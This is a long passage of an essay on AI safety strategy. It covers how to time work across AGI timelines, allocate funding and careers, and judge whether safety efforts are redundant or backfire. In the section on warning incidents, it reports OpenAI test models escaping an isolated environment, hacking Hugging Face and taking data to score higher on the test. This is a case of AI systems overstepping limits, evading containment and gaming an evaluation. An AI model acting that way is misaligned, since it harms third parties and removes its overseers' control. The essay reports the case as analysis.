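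That advice relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, while the median leading researcher gave the same chance by 2050. The decade Ord set aside for building ended in 2024, and many forecasters now expect such AI much sooner than 2040. Someone who accepts all five effects should do more direct work now than Ord recommended then, because the problem is easier to see and growth has less time to compound.

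### Two models with opposite answers

Besides causing nearsightedness, distance affects how many people can help. If AI comes soon, only people working now can prepare for it, but if it comes later, many others will have had time to help. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built two models to weigh these effects, with "soon" meaning that human-level AI arrives within 20 years and "later" meaning that it arrives in the 50 years after that.

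The first model covers only the direct value of the work:

value of soon work / value of later work = (pS/pL) × (nS/nL) × (rL/rS)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would turn out to be, and r is the total work everyone will have done before AI arrives. The formula divides by r because returns are logarithmic, so an extra unit of work is worth less when the total is larger.

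Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their medians made the soon case 0.22 times as likely as the later one and today's work 1.5 times as relevant to it. They also expected the later case to receive ten times as much work in total:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

An extra unit of work on the soon case was worth about 3.3 times as much as one on the later case, even though the soon case was much less likely.

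This assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. The second model makes the opposite assumption, that effort grows exponentially from the effort already made. Someone who raises the total by 1% today then keeps it 1% higher at every later date. The ratio becomes:

(pS/pL) × (hL/hS) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

Here h is the amount of work already done on each case. The median estimate was that the later case had received three times as much work as the soon case. Work on the later case is now about one and a half times as valuable as work on the soon case.

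Suppose people have done 100 person-years of work on the soon case and 300 on the later one, and that the totals will reach 1,000 and 10,000 before AI arrives. In the first model, an extra person-year adds 0.1% to the soon total and 0.01% to the later one, a tenfold difference. In the second, it adds 1% to today's soon total and 0.33% to today's later total, and both percentages last until AI arrives. The difference falls to threefold because early work on the later case recruits people whose work would otherwise have diluted its effect. With a probability ratio of 0.22, the soon case needs an advantage of more than 4.5 from the other factors. Its advantage is 15 in the first model, which also counts relevance, and 3 in the second, which doesn't, so the first model favors the soon case and the second favors the later one.

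Cotton-Barratt meant the models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them. The inputs were also so uncertain that the first model's ratio ranges from 0.12, using the lowest estimate for every factor, to 153, using the highest. The models are more useful for identifying which facts matter than for choosing between the cases.

Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people would neglect scenarios where powerful AI comes soon because they hate looking foolish. If someone spends 20 years preparing for an event with a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, people will probably think in hindsight that the chance was zero and the work was wasted.

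### The same models with today's probabilities

In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra recalls that a decade ago, 20 years was considered a short timeline for AGI. Now even people relatively sceptical of AI catastrophe often expect AGI within five or ten years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives later dates than that. Interpolating linearly between the median expert's dates from the spring survey gives AGI about a 33% chance within 20 years and a 45% chance in the 50 years after that. The probability ratio is then 0.73 instead of 0.22, which is still enough for both models to favour the soon case.

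Few people today would call 2046 soon, though, so the table also includes earlier cut-offs. The table changes only the probabilities and keeps the 2015 medians for everything else.

| Whose probabilities | "Soon" | "Later" | Probability ratio | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt's colleagues, 2015 | Within 20 years | The next 50 years | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Within 20 years | The next 50 years | 0.73 | 11 | 2.2 |
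| Ord, March 2026 | Within 5 years | 5 to 100 years | 0.29 | 4.3 | 0.86 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Before 2028 | Any time after that | 0.54 to 1.9 | 8 to 28 | 1.6 to 5.6 |

The milestones differ. Ord's is AI that doubles the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. Lifland and colleagues' range comes from the 35% to 65% chance they give to AI that can automate all white-collar work.

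With a five-year cut-off, Ord's probabilities give almost the same split as in 2015, with one model favouring each case. The other factors have probably changed too. If people have by now done as much work on the soon case as on the later one, the 3 in the second model becomes 1 and the panel's 2.2 falls to 0.73, which favours the later case again. On the other hand, a two-year cut-off leaves so little time for work on the soon case that the tenfold difference in the first model may be far too small. Todd's finding that experts have recently expected AI to progress more slowly than it did also suggests that the panel's ratio is too low.

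### What a cut in risk is worth at different dates

So far, preventing a catastrophe has counted equally whenever AI arrives. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill question this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note dated 22 January. If people avoid an AI takeover but a dictator then controls the world's resources, avoiding it has achieved less. They therefore calculate:

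value of the work = cut in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

To estimate the second factor, each of them multiplied four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people gains control of nearly everything, that no other catastrophe does lasting damage, that enough of the people with power have good values, and that society avoids serious mistakes in working out and reconciling what it wants. Assuming AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, Taylor puts these at 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 0.21 on a scale where 0 is a takeover and 1 is a nearly ideal future.

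For automation by the end of 2035, Taylor's figure is 0.27, which is 1.29 times the figure for 2027. MacAskill's figures are much lower, at 0.044 for 2027 and 0.068 for 2035, but the ratio between them is similar, at 1.54. Both expect that if automation comes later, AI will advance more slowly afterward, which would give institutions more time to react and make a seizure of power harder. Both estimates are lower for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because Taylor and MacAskill think that China is more likely to lead by then and that power would be more concentrated if it did.

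Suppose someone could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point if automation comes in 2035. To do as much good if it comes in 2027, they would have to cut the risk by 1.29 points on Taylor's figures or 1.54 on MacAskill's. This comparison leaves out how likely each date is. If 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, the required cut falls to 0.65 or 0.77 points. For anyone who shares Lifland and colleagues' November forecast, the relative likelihood of the two dates matters more than Taylor's and MacAskill's ratios.

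The ratios are also very rough. Taylor calls several of the inputs "illegible guesses". Taylor puts the chance that people with good enough values hold power in the 2027 case at 57%, while MacAskill puts it at 16%. Taylor's published probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note. The authors admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the highest value on 2027. They rightly consider the conceptual point more important than the numbers. A plan that slightly reduces takeover risk by giving one government unchecked control of AI could do harm overall.

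Their reasoning leads to a different answer for work that improves a future without an AI takeover, such as preventing a group from using AI to stage a coup. That work helps only if people avoid an AI takeover, and Taylor and MacAskill think they are more likely to avoid one if AI comes later. They tentatively advise people doing this work to focus on later arrival dates, such as 2045.

### Why workers and funders get different advice

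For takeover risk, Taylor and MacAskill advise experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately to focus on AI arriving early, and funders to focus on it arriving closer to 2035. The advice differs because some resources take longer to become useful. Someone who already knows the Senate Commerce Committee's staff can send them a clause in January, but a donor with $50 million can't create ten such people by then. If AI comes in 2027, the shortage will be of people, and tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well. With more time, donors can start organisations and train their staff. There might also be a long period in which donors could hire AI systems to do research under human control, and so spend much more.

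There is still a case for spending some resources before 2035. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who divides money each year between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. With a median date of 2030 for AGI, the best plan was to spend an average of 25% to 35% of the capital each year until 2030. With a median of 2050, it was about 5% to 15% a year. Funders concerned about AI risk were spending at most 3% a year when the model came out.

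The model also included a "fire alarm", a clear warning shortly before AGI arrives, after which the funder spends what is left. A six-month warning improved the funder's results by 36%, even though the funder could use only a tenth of the money in that time. METR's November report on Anthropic's acceleration may be as close to such a warning as funders will get.

The exact percentages deserve little trust, because Cook and Corlouer chose most of the inputs themselves and accounted only crudely for work by people outside the community. Their best guess for growth in the funder's capital was also optimistic, at 20% a year at first. A funder may not still have the money it plans to spend in ten years. Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation as a major funder, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind it filed for bankruptcy 18 days after they published.

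### Whether to take a degree or write a book

In Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, Trevor Levin of the funder Coefficient Giving applies this reasoning to one person's choice. Suppose someone could start a two-year master's degree in public policy in January 2027 and would then have 40% more impact each year until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033 and nothing afterwards counts, both options have the same impact, because skipping the degree gives seven years of work and taking it gives five years at 1.4 times the impact.

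Levin objects to treating the arrival of AI as a deadline, because people will make important decisions both before and after it. Drawing on a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, he puts 15% of the importance of all those decisions before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. The last period doesn't affect the choice, because the degree no longer makes a difference by then. The comparison is:

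no degree: 15 + 25 + 20 = 60

degree: 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63

The degree is now slightly better. But Levin also thinks that work before 2029 is worth about three times as much as work in the following eight years, because fewer people are doing it and it is clearer which companies and politicians matter. With that weighting, skipping the degree scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, and the degree still scores 63. The degree would have to double the person's impact for the two scores to be equal.

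Levin took the factor of three from an internal survey that had asked a slightly different question, and admits that it may be completely wrong. Even if it is, skipping the degree is still better as long as work before 2029 is worth more than 1.2 times as much as later work. So someone who already has a useful job offer should probably take it. The choice is different for people who can't get a policy job without the degree, because their two years before 2029 would contribute little either way.

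Ord reaches a more favourable conclusion about slow projects. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have real impact, from planning it to people acting on it. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. So the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, and if it was several times better than the next option, it still is. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an impact, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines and how neglected direct work is now.

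The 80% would be lower for a reader who expects earlier dates. Multiplier reports that Greenblatt sees an even chance of fully automated AI research by March 2031. By that forecast, a book started today would keep less than half its value. That may be too pessimistic, since a book could influence decisions made after that date.

Ord's slow projects turned out well. Giving What We Can, the charity pledge group he started with MacAskill in 2009, has more than 10,000 members. When he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what "AI governance" meant, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples are selected successes, and they began when there was more time, but they show what a field would have lost if everyone had planned only for the next three years.

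### A portfolio across dates

A field of several hundred people can prepare well for every date when advanced AI might arrive, which one person can't do. Suppose 100 people work on AI governance, advanced AI has a 30% chance of arriving early and a 70% chance of arriving late, and success would be worth the same in both cases. If returns to their work are logarithmic, the best split matches the probabilities, with 30 people preparing for early arrival and 70 for late arrival.

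Now suppose another 100 people will join, but only in time to help with late arrival. The best division of all 200 is 60 for early arrival and 140 for late arrival. The 60 must all come from the original 100, which is twice as many as if that group were divided by the probabilities alone. If the newcomers won't join unless someone recruits and trains them, some of the other 40 should do that. Both of Cotton-Barratt's models are partly right about such a field.

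Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society prepare too little for advanced AI arriving early, while people who already work on AI risk may prepare too little for it arriving late. He admits it is hard to know what everyone is doing. Levin suspects the AI safety field is already close to the right balance, with about 44% of the weight on the years before 2029. Nobody has published a count of this work that would settle the question.

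Preparing for late arrival also affects what advocates should say now. By 2035, different politicians will be in office and different companies may be leading, so work tailored to today's leaders will lose much of its value. Telling legislators that AI will take over in 2027 may get more attention this winter, but they may stop listening in 2029 if nothing has happened. Advocates can avoid most of that risk by giving a range of dates.

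The table shows what each route can plausibly deliver in one, three and ten years. These timings are judgements based on past cases. For example, SB 53 came a year after a veto, and the 2023 executive order came about five years after early papers on computing power.

| Route | Within one year | Within three years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance research | Corrections to a pending bill or rule | A new design that becomes a legal duty | A new research field |
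| Social research | A poll or message test for a current campaign | Evidence of whether changes in opinion last | A long record of how opinion responds to AI's effects |
| AI forecasting | An estimate for a decision already on someone's desk | A scored record that shows whose forecasts to trust | Tests of today's long-range forecasts |
| Advocacy | Meetings, public supporters and amendments | A law, especially where an earlier bill came close | A mass movement or support for a treaty |
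| Government posts | Advice from people who are already senior | Influence for new staff who learn quickly | Senior office for people who start in junior or state posts |
| Pressure on or inside companies | Changes that cost the company little | New safety policies across several companies | Little that anyone can plan now, because the leading companies may change |
| Funding | More work by groups that can expand immediately | New organisations with trained staff | Large institutions, or research by AI workers under human control |
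| Field building | Experienced people moved into urgent jobs | Graduates of fellowships and degrees in junior posts | Careers of today's students, and a stronger AI safety community in China |

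## Checking whether the effort is redundant or harmful

Well-timed work can still achieve nothing if somebody else would have done it or a rival cancels its effect, and some work backfires. Four questions catch most of these problems:

1. Would it have happened anyway?
2. Will others respond by doing less, or by pushing back?
3. Could it make things worse?
4. Will competitive pressures undo it?

### Would it have happened anyway?

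AI companies have commercial reasons to work on safety, since a harmful model can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits or regulation. According to an argument that circulated in 2026, a company increases its safety budget until another dollar spent on safety would earn no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable. The argument concludes that if outsiders do some of the same safety work for free, the company will do less of it and the total amount won't change.

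Suppose engineers cost the same in either job, and one more engineer working on capabilities earns the company $4 million a year. The first safety engineer is worth almost $6 million, and each later one is worth $50,000 less than the one before. The company employs 40, because the 40th is worth exactly $4 million (6 − 0.05 × 40 = 4). With these invented figures, outsiders have the following options:

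| What outsiders do | Safety engineers the company employs | Total safety work, in engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 |
| Donate the work of ten safety engineers | 30 | 40 |
| Build a tool that makes each safety engineer 25% more productive | 45 | 56 |
| Pass a law that makes each safety engineer worth $1 million more to the company | 60 | 60 |

The donated work adds nothing to safety and lets the company spend ten salaries on capabilities instead. The tool helps because each salary now buys more safety, which gives the company a financial reason to do more safety work. The law helps by making it more expensive to neglect safety. The argument therefore favours political advocacy, along with research that companies have little reason to fund, such as ways to verify a treaty.

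The same test applies to nontechnical work. A fellowship adds little if AI companies would have recruited and trained the same people themselves. Someone who takes a compliance job that the company had to fill anyway adds only the difference between their work and what the next candidate would have done.

The model is too simple, though. Executives don't know what the 40th safety engineer is worth, and no single company has much reason to pay for work that benefits all of them. A company is more likely to offset only part of a donation. If it cuts six engineers for every ten that outsiders donate, the donation still adds four.

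Work that would have happened anyway can still be valuable if it happens sooner. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. People worried about advanced AI helped to develop the method, but it also made chatbots much better products, so the market might have produced it without them, perhaps two years later. It is debatable whether getting the method earlier did any good, because it also made AI profitable sooner. Dafoe still considers safety research a good bet, but recommends looking for work that the market wouldn't do in time, such as research on AI systems that hide their real goals.

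### Will others do less, or push back?

In the 2026 argument, safety effort also works like a thermostat. Visible incidents alarm companies and governments, which then put more effort into safety. Incidents then become rarer, so the alarm fades and the effort falls again. If this is right, outsiders who prevent incidents also reduce the alarm that would have made others act.

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the main example, an incident in July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. They were in what OpenAI called a "highly isolated environment", but they could reach an internal service for downloading approved software. By exploiting a flaw there that nobody had known about, the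 models got into more of OpenAI's systems and eventually reached the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have material related to the test. They then broke into its systems and took information that helped them score higher.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the attack and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible. It said AI agents had carried out thousands of actions over a weekend. OpenAI admitted five days later that the agents were its own. The immediate damage was limited, but when Booth wrote, the public still didn't know how long the agents had run or what instructions they had received.

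The incident caused alarm. The White House was monitoring it within two days (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed containment failures too, and a member of Congress had given the keynote at a policy event on the subject co-hosted by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026). The AI employees' open letter and the executives' calls for a slowdown also came after OpenAI's disclosure. But Congress still hadn't passed a law by December. There is even less evidence for the other half of the cycle, that quiet periods reduce effort, because there has hardly been a quiet period since.

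Incidents that stay inside a company seem to have much less effect. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been "happening for a while" internally, yet the company didn't monitor models by default while evaluating them. Frequent near misses can make people complacent. NASA engineers had seen damaged seals on several space shuttle flights before a seal failed and destroyed Challenger in 1986.

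The thermostat argument implies that if only a serious warning will persuade governments to regulate AI, preventing small incidents may delay regulation until AI is too capable to contain. Its author would welcome more warning signs and thinks work that prevents them may be slightly harmful.

Letting small AI incidents happen as warnings makes sense only if they very rarely become catastrophes. As a rough example, suppose a law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and one more small incident would raise the chance of that law by 1 point. The incident reduces the risk by 0.01 × 0.02, or 1 in 5,000. If more than 1 in 5,000 such incidents turned into the catastrophe, letting them happen would do more harm than good. Nobody can be confident that the rate is lower than that for agents that are already breaking into other companies' systems. The calculation also leaves out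 the harm to people in the small incidents, who didn't agree to serve as a warning.

Making incidents more visible would be better than having more of them. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face incident. As Booth points out, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a report only when mass casualties or over $1 billion of damage are at risk. Lower thresholds would let legislators learn from near misses, as aviation regulators do when pilots report them. Advocates also have to explain what happened. One advocate who briefs German politicians found that they were often shocked by the details of the Hugging Face incident, though it had been in the news.

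Opponents can respond to advocacy by lobbying harder. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, says the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. He says the governor signed a weaker version after lobbying from OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others.

This kind of pushback rarely cancels the whole gain. In the earlier model, success depends on the advocates' share of all lobbying. With 56 advocates against 900 opponents, that share is 5.9%. Doubling the advocates raises it to 11.1% if the companies don't respond, and to 10.5% if they hire one lobbyist for each new advocate. To keep the share at 5.9%, the companies would have to hire 900 lobbyists in response to 56 new advocates. They could afford that, but they would probably do it only if they thought they were about to lose.

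### Could it make things worse?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, worries that early rules will be hard to change if they turn out to be wrong. "Regulation invites path dependency", he told 80,000 Hours in December 2025. If AI concentrates wealth in a few companies, models that anyone can download might be one of the best protections, and a law written to prevent another danger could make such models impractical. Ball isn't sure that open models are good, because he thinks nobody knows enough about the technology yet to decide. For example, nobody knows whether future models will learn new skills by keeping more text in memory or by changing their own weights (the numbers that determine how they behave), and the two methods would need different rules.

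Ball does support early action when both the threat and the remedy are clear. Quantum computers will be able to break today's encryption, so governments are right to adopt new encryption now. He opposed California's SB 1047 but supported its successor, SB 53, partly because OpenAI's first reasoning model had convinced him that AI was about to improve quickly.

Existing incident-reporting rules give Ball's fear some support. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that legislators wrote the Act's definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. The definition fits the Hugging Face case badly. However, Ball mostly fears excessive requirements, whereas this definition and the American thresholds require too little of companies. American AI rules have also been easy to undo so far. The Trump administration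 undid both the 2023 executive order and the AI Diffusion Rule, though statutes are harder to repeal.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, argued for acting early because a government that waits until it understands the problem may act too late, and the technology may never be stable. Early rules, he argued, also give officials time to learn from their mistakes. Ball replied that a policy affecting millions of people requires more confidence than a personal bet. He has since joined OpenAI, as he explained on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now has an interest in the matter, though he held this view before he joined. Advocates can partly address his concern by proposing rules that expire unless legislators renew them, or thresholds that an agency can adjust.

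Another fear is that warnings about powerful AI encourage people to build it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the word "pessimization" for achieving the opposite of one's goal. In his view, early campaigners convinced people that advanced AI would matter enormously but gave them little to do about the danger, so some of them founded companies to develop it. There is good evidence for at least one case. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. (Altman may have been teasing a critic.)

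A reply on LessWrong, *pessimization is just ordinary failure*, argues that Ngo should compare campaigners with whoever would have taken their place, rather than with an imaginary movement that makes no mistakes. It argues that without the AI safety community, the people thinking about advanced AI early on would probably have been optimists who barely noticed the risks, and somebody would have founded AI companies anyway. Ngo accepted that his term "pessimization" could be used to demoralise people.

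The reply is right about the comparison, but it doesn't show that the early campaigns did more good than harm, because we can't observe the replacement. The danger of inspiring new companies is probably smaller now that every investor has heard of AI. Governments may be a bigger concern. An advocate who briefs European officials reported that Anthropic's Mythos model led to a strong push for Europe to have its own AI, while safety seemed to become a lower priority. Advocates usually answer that raising awareness backfires when it comes without a request, and that they now have specific laws and standards to ask for. If the most obvious response to a campaign's message is to build AI faster, the message needs changing.

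Partisanship is a third worry. If voters come to see AI safety as one party's cause, politicians in the other party have a reason to oppose it whatever they think of the risk. That would be especially damaging in the Senate, where most bills need votes from both parties. Polls already show that Democrats and Republicans differ in how seriously they take the risks. Advocates may not have caused this difference, since President Trump's attitude to regulation and his ties to technology companies could also explain it.

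AI policy could become more partisan, so it is only a partial answer to say, as some advocates do, that it already is partisan and that keeping quiet won't prevent this. A better answer is that Republicans and Democrats have worked together. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill for compulsory testing while the Republican administration was pushing against such requirements. Ball also thinks that people who fear AI catastrophe fit better on the political right than on the left. He noticed that SB 53 was much less contentious than SB 1047, which suggests that a bill's content and how its sponsors negotiate affect how divisive it becomes. A group that has only Democratic sponsors should probably spend its next month looking for a Republican, even if another Democrat would be easier to recruit.

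Forecasts can also encourage a race. A minister who reads that AI will give one country a decisive advantage by 2028 may conclude that their own country should slow down and negotiate, or try to get there first. Nuclear weapons are a precedent. Leo Szilard, who had foreseen the need for global control, helped to write the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The American government started research, and a 1941 British report predicting that a bomb was feasible led it to go much faster, although Germany never came close to building one.

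The evidence for AI is weaker. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays from 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecast AGI by about 2027 and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China. According to The Cognitive Revolution, an oblique line in the AI Action Plan about joining up the nation's data centres in a crisis resembles Aschenbrenner's thinking. The resemblance doesn't show that the essays changed the policy, and American officials had many other reasons to want to beat China.

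Companies also publish their own forecasts. OpenAI has said that it aims to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, so its rivals would learn little from an independent forecast of the same thing. But they could learn from a forecast of the danger, which companies tend to play down in their announcements. Kokotajlo and colleagues have published scenarios of a slowdown as well as a race. Other forecasters could do something similar by publishing both the date when someone might win a race and the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. It is uncertain whether officials would pay attention to that chance, and nobody seems to have tested this.

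### Will competitive pressures undo it?

Before he worked on AI, Dafoe studied who controls technological change. He concluded that a push in one direction often produces a push back, so history isn't simply the sum of what people try to do. Historians have an old saying that technology only opens a door, and Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". A group can ignore a new technology for a while, but if a rival uses the technology to become richer or stronger, the group eventually has to adopt it or lose resources to the rival.

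Dafoe's main case is Japan. From the 17th century its rulers brought gun-making under central control and, in his account, paid the makers not to produce guns until the country lost the technology. This lasted about 200 years, though historians dispute how completely Japan gave up guns. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated their cannons, and promised to return with more. Within 15 years a revolution had begun to modernise the country. Japan could choose its own way of life only as long as stronger countries left it alone, and being an island probably gave it more time than a country on the Asian mainland would have had.

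By this reasoning, a safety measure that puts one company at a disadvantage will last only until a rival gets close. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause on the grounds that its competitors would carry on. Dafoe advises people to put their effort where it will have a lasting effect. Measures that cost little or make a product better can survive competition, and so can an enforceable rule that binds every competitor. Choices made just before a large investment also tend to last because they are expensive to reverse, although Dafoe thinks people often exaggerate this effect.

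Governance work can sometimes change the competition itself. American companies that agreed to slow down together might break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from jointly restricting output. Ball has expressed interest in the Federal Trade Commission publishing a letter saying that it wouldn't treat a narrowly defined safety agreement as a cartel, but he warned that companies could use such an agreement to disguise ordinary anti-competitive behaviour. Drafting the letter so that it covers a joint pause but not price-fixing would be a good project for a governance researcher with legal training.

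Many historians and sociologists of technology reject Dafoe's approach. Their studies of how people developed the bicycle or the aeroplane show competing designs, arguments and decisions that could have gone another way. Critics who apply this to AI say that describing AGI as inevitable keeps citizens from imagining alternatives and gives executives an excuse for decisions they could have made differently. Dafoe replied that people who want to shape history need an accurate picture of what is possible, or they will waste effort where the pressure against them is strongest. His employer benefits if people believe that AI development can't be stopped, but he reached this view as a doctoral student, long before he worked there.

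Both sides can cite real cases, and much of the difference between those cases comes from the size of the advantage at stake. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and never resumed its programme, although the Soviet Union secretly built a huge one. Nuclear weapons already deterred attack, so American leaders had little to gain from biological ones. AI offers far larger military and economic advantages, so the pressure Dafoe describes is strong.

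But competition also depends on what rivals believe about each other. If officials in Washington and Beijing each assume the other will never slow down, neither will offer an agreement, and both will take the resulting race as proof they were right. Dafoe himself thinks military competition has weakened over the past century and that global coordination would let people use even imperfectly controlled AI safely. So when an executive says a slowdown is impossible, it is reasonable to ask which rival would refuse one and whether anybody has proposed it to them.

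## Choosing a job or a grant, and reviewing the result

What would have happened anyway also matters when considering a single job offer, because the employer can usually hire someone else. Personal fit is how well someone would do the job compared with other people. Replaceability is how much of the work somebody else would do if that person turned it down.

Suppose Dana has two job offers. The first, on a Senate committee's staff, produces 10 units of good a year at a standard level of performance, 1.0. Dana would perform at 1.2 and the next candidate at 1.0. The second, running a small fellowship, produces 4 units a year at the standard level. Dana would perform at 1.0, and nobody else would take the job.

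Senate job: 10 × (1.2 − 1.0) = 2

fellowship job: 4 × (1.0 − 0) = 4

The fellowship job adds twice as much, although the Senate job matters more. This assumes that the fellowship job would otherwise stay empty all year, and that the other candidate for the Senate job would do nothing useful if Dana took it. The second assumption is less plausible. If that candidate would do work worth 3 units elsewhere, Dana adds 5 by taking the Senate job. The Senate job is also better if that candidate would perform below 0.8 in it.

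A job can be hard to fill even when many people apply. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but few have the skills employers want, and the best candidate is often much better than the second best. One round of a policy fellowship at the research institute IAPS drew thousands of applications, while a job helping to run it drew only a few qualified people. Dana can ask both employers how long the job has been open and what they would do if she turned it down. Their answers may be flattering, but she can check how long the job has been open from the date of the advertisement.

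### The case for field building

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) supports jobs like the fellowship one by arguing that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI risk almost doubles their own lifetime impact. The argument depends on whether such persuasion works, and Bergal's main evidence for that is a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving.

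The 329 respondents worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They listed the four biggest influences on their careers without seeing a list of options, and 60% named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team funded. University groups came first, with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20%.

Bergal warns that the team found some respondents through the organisations it was assessing, that respondents knew who was asking, and that the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022. A bigger problem is that the survey can't show how many people attended the same programmes and then did something else, or how many would have entered the field anyway. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving told Bergal that friends at Oxford had led her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months earlier than she otherwise would have, which is only 5% of a ten-year career. But the founder of Apollo Research,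 which tests AI models, said Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS, a research fellowship.

80,000 Hours offers a calculation for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Nearly 1,000 of its more than 7,000 students now have full-time jobs in the field. If the courses made each of them 10% more likely to join, BlueDot can take credit for about 91 careers:

1,000 − 1,000/1.1 ≈ 91

BlueDot had seven staff when 80,000 Hours wrote, so that is 13 careers per employee. But the 10% is an assumption. At 1%, the total falls to about 10 careers, or between one and two per employee, and direct work might be as good. BlueDot could measure the effect by choosing at random among equally qualified applicants, then comparing the jobs of those it chose and those it didn't two years later. Bergal and 80,000 Hours also have an interest in the answer, since Bergal's team gave away over $150 million for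 this work in 2025 and 80,000 Hours is one of its grantees.

One of the leaders surveyed in February complained that most fellowships serve as internships for AI companies. There is little public evidence for or against this. Of the nine people whose careers Bergal describes, two work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI and two at Coefficient Giving, but Bergal chose the examples. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but this figure doesn't separate those on company safety teams from the rest. Funders who think companies would have trained these people themselves should ask programmes for that breakdown.

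The mix of training is easier to criticise. The field-building groups Kairos and Constellation estimate that about 2,000 research fellows will finish programmes in 2026, compared with 300 fellows in all other kinds of work. One reader of Bergal's piece expected perhaps half of the people who start studying AI safety next year never to catch up with AI at research, but agreed the problem was much smaller for policy and communications. If that is right, an extra programme for organisers or policy staff is a better investment than another for junior researchers.

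### Whether talent or money is scarcer

The money available has grown since February, when AI safety leaders thought talent was the tighter limit. The funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave roughly $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. (Some of this is double-counted, and the largest item, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, covers other catastrophic risks too.)

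Much more funding may follow from Anthropic's IPO. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts at about $144 billion, based on the closing share price on 23 November. If 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.4 billion. The founders have pledged another $112 billion, but their pledges aren't legally binding. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

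Established organisations are mostly short of people, especially experienced managers and operations staff. Funders have had the same problem. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from this spring, Coefficient Giving said it had extended a deadline because too few people had applied. By mid-October it was advertising no jobs, so the shortage may have eased.

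Money is still scarce for newcomers and for groups that large funders avoid. In its first round, grantmaking.ai had $1 million to give and funded 33 of 581 applications. Beginners who want training often cannot get a place on a programme, because many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and there are too few senior people to supervise more.

### The small donor

Timing matters more than usual for someone with a few thousand dollars to give. If returns are logarithmic and a cause will have three times as much money in a year, a dollar given now does three times as much good as one given then. An ordinary investment wouldn't grow enough in a year to make up the difference. For this reason Kaufman (2025), who had usually given away half of each year's income, considered dipping into savings in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*

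That leaves about six months. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, a guide for charities, expected the money to reach donor-advised funds in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest. These accounts hold money for charity and have no deadline for paying it out, so the wait could be longer. A gift now helps most if the group would otherwise have to drop a project before that money arrives. A group with a year's costs in the bank might just save the gift.

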